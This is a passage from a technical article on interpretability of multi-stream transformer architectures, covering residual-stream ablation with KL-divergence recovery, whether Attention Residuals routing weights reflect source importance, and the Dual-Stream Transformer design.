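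The measure of change was the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If the divergence is 2 with both streams missing and 0.5 after restoring one, the recovery is 75%. The table shows the average recovery over all layers.

| Stream left at zero | Restoring 0 | Restoring 1 | Restoring 2 | Restoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
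| 1 | 84.4% | – | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 58.5% | – | 71.5% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 66.6% | 72.8% | – |

Restoring stream 3 while stream 1 stayed at zero recovered 82.4%, but restoring stream 1 while stream 3 stayed at zero recovered only 66.6%. The model could therefore do without stream 1 more easily than stream 3, although their activations were relatively similar. Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 while the other stayed at zero recovered a lot, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy.

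High recovery in both directions doesn't by itself show that two streams are redundant. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams contribute equally to the same logits and neither can replace the other. Removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one, so the divergence is about four times as large. Restoring either stream therefore gives a recovery of about 75% without any redundancy. The changes in this experiment were often large, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but the percentages still need a baseline. This doesn't affect the asymmetry between streams 1 and 3.

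### Do the weights in Attention Residuals explain anything?

There is still little interpretability research on Attention Residuals. The softmax weights are an obvious place to start, because the model computes them explicitly. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested whether these weights show which sources matter in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that used the block version. The model came from independently written code, not from Moonshot.

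The task was to look up a value in a short list of key-value pairs and choose it from four options. Javadov removed one type of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights so they added up to 1 again, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. A fall of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

| Source | Weight in attention layers | Fall after removal | Weight in MLP layers | Fall after removal |
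|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current group so far | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Last finished group | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

MLP layers gave the current group more than twice as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did five times as much damage as removing the current group. The last finished group received nearly a tenth of the weight but hardly mattered. Ranking the sources by weight would therefore put them in the wrong order of importance.

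Some of the mismatch may arise because the weights in the table are averages over all layers, while nearly all of the embedding's effect occurred in the MLP layers of the first third of the network. Those layers have few other sources, so little can replace the embedding when it is removed. A weight also doesn't measure the length or direction of the vector it multiplies. The contribution to the next layer is c_ij v_i, and its effect depends on how that layer processes it.

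As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same code with a fixed rule for the weights. The software displayed weights for this model too, but they came only from the rule and were the same for every text. Weights that a researcher adds to a finished model in this way are not evidence of how the model works.

### A design meant for interpretation

The designs so far are meant to improve predictions. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) instead splits the residual stream in two to make the model easier to understand. Attention layers write to one stream and MLP layers to the other, so a researcher can tell which kind of layer wrote a given piece of information. The design can also restrict how attention heads mix their information.

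In models with 29 million parameters, keeping the heads completely separate raised the loss by 8%. A milder restriction, which lets heads exchange information only through single-number weights, raised it by 2.5%. These results come from very small models, and the increases could be larger or smaller at the size of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.
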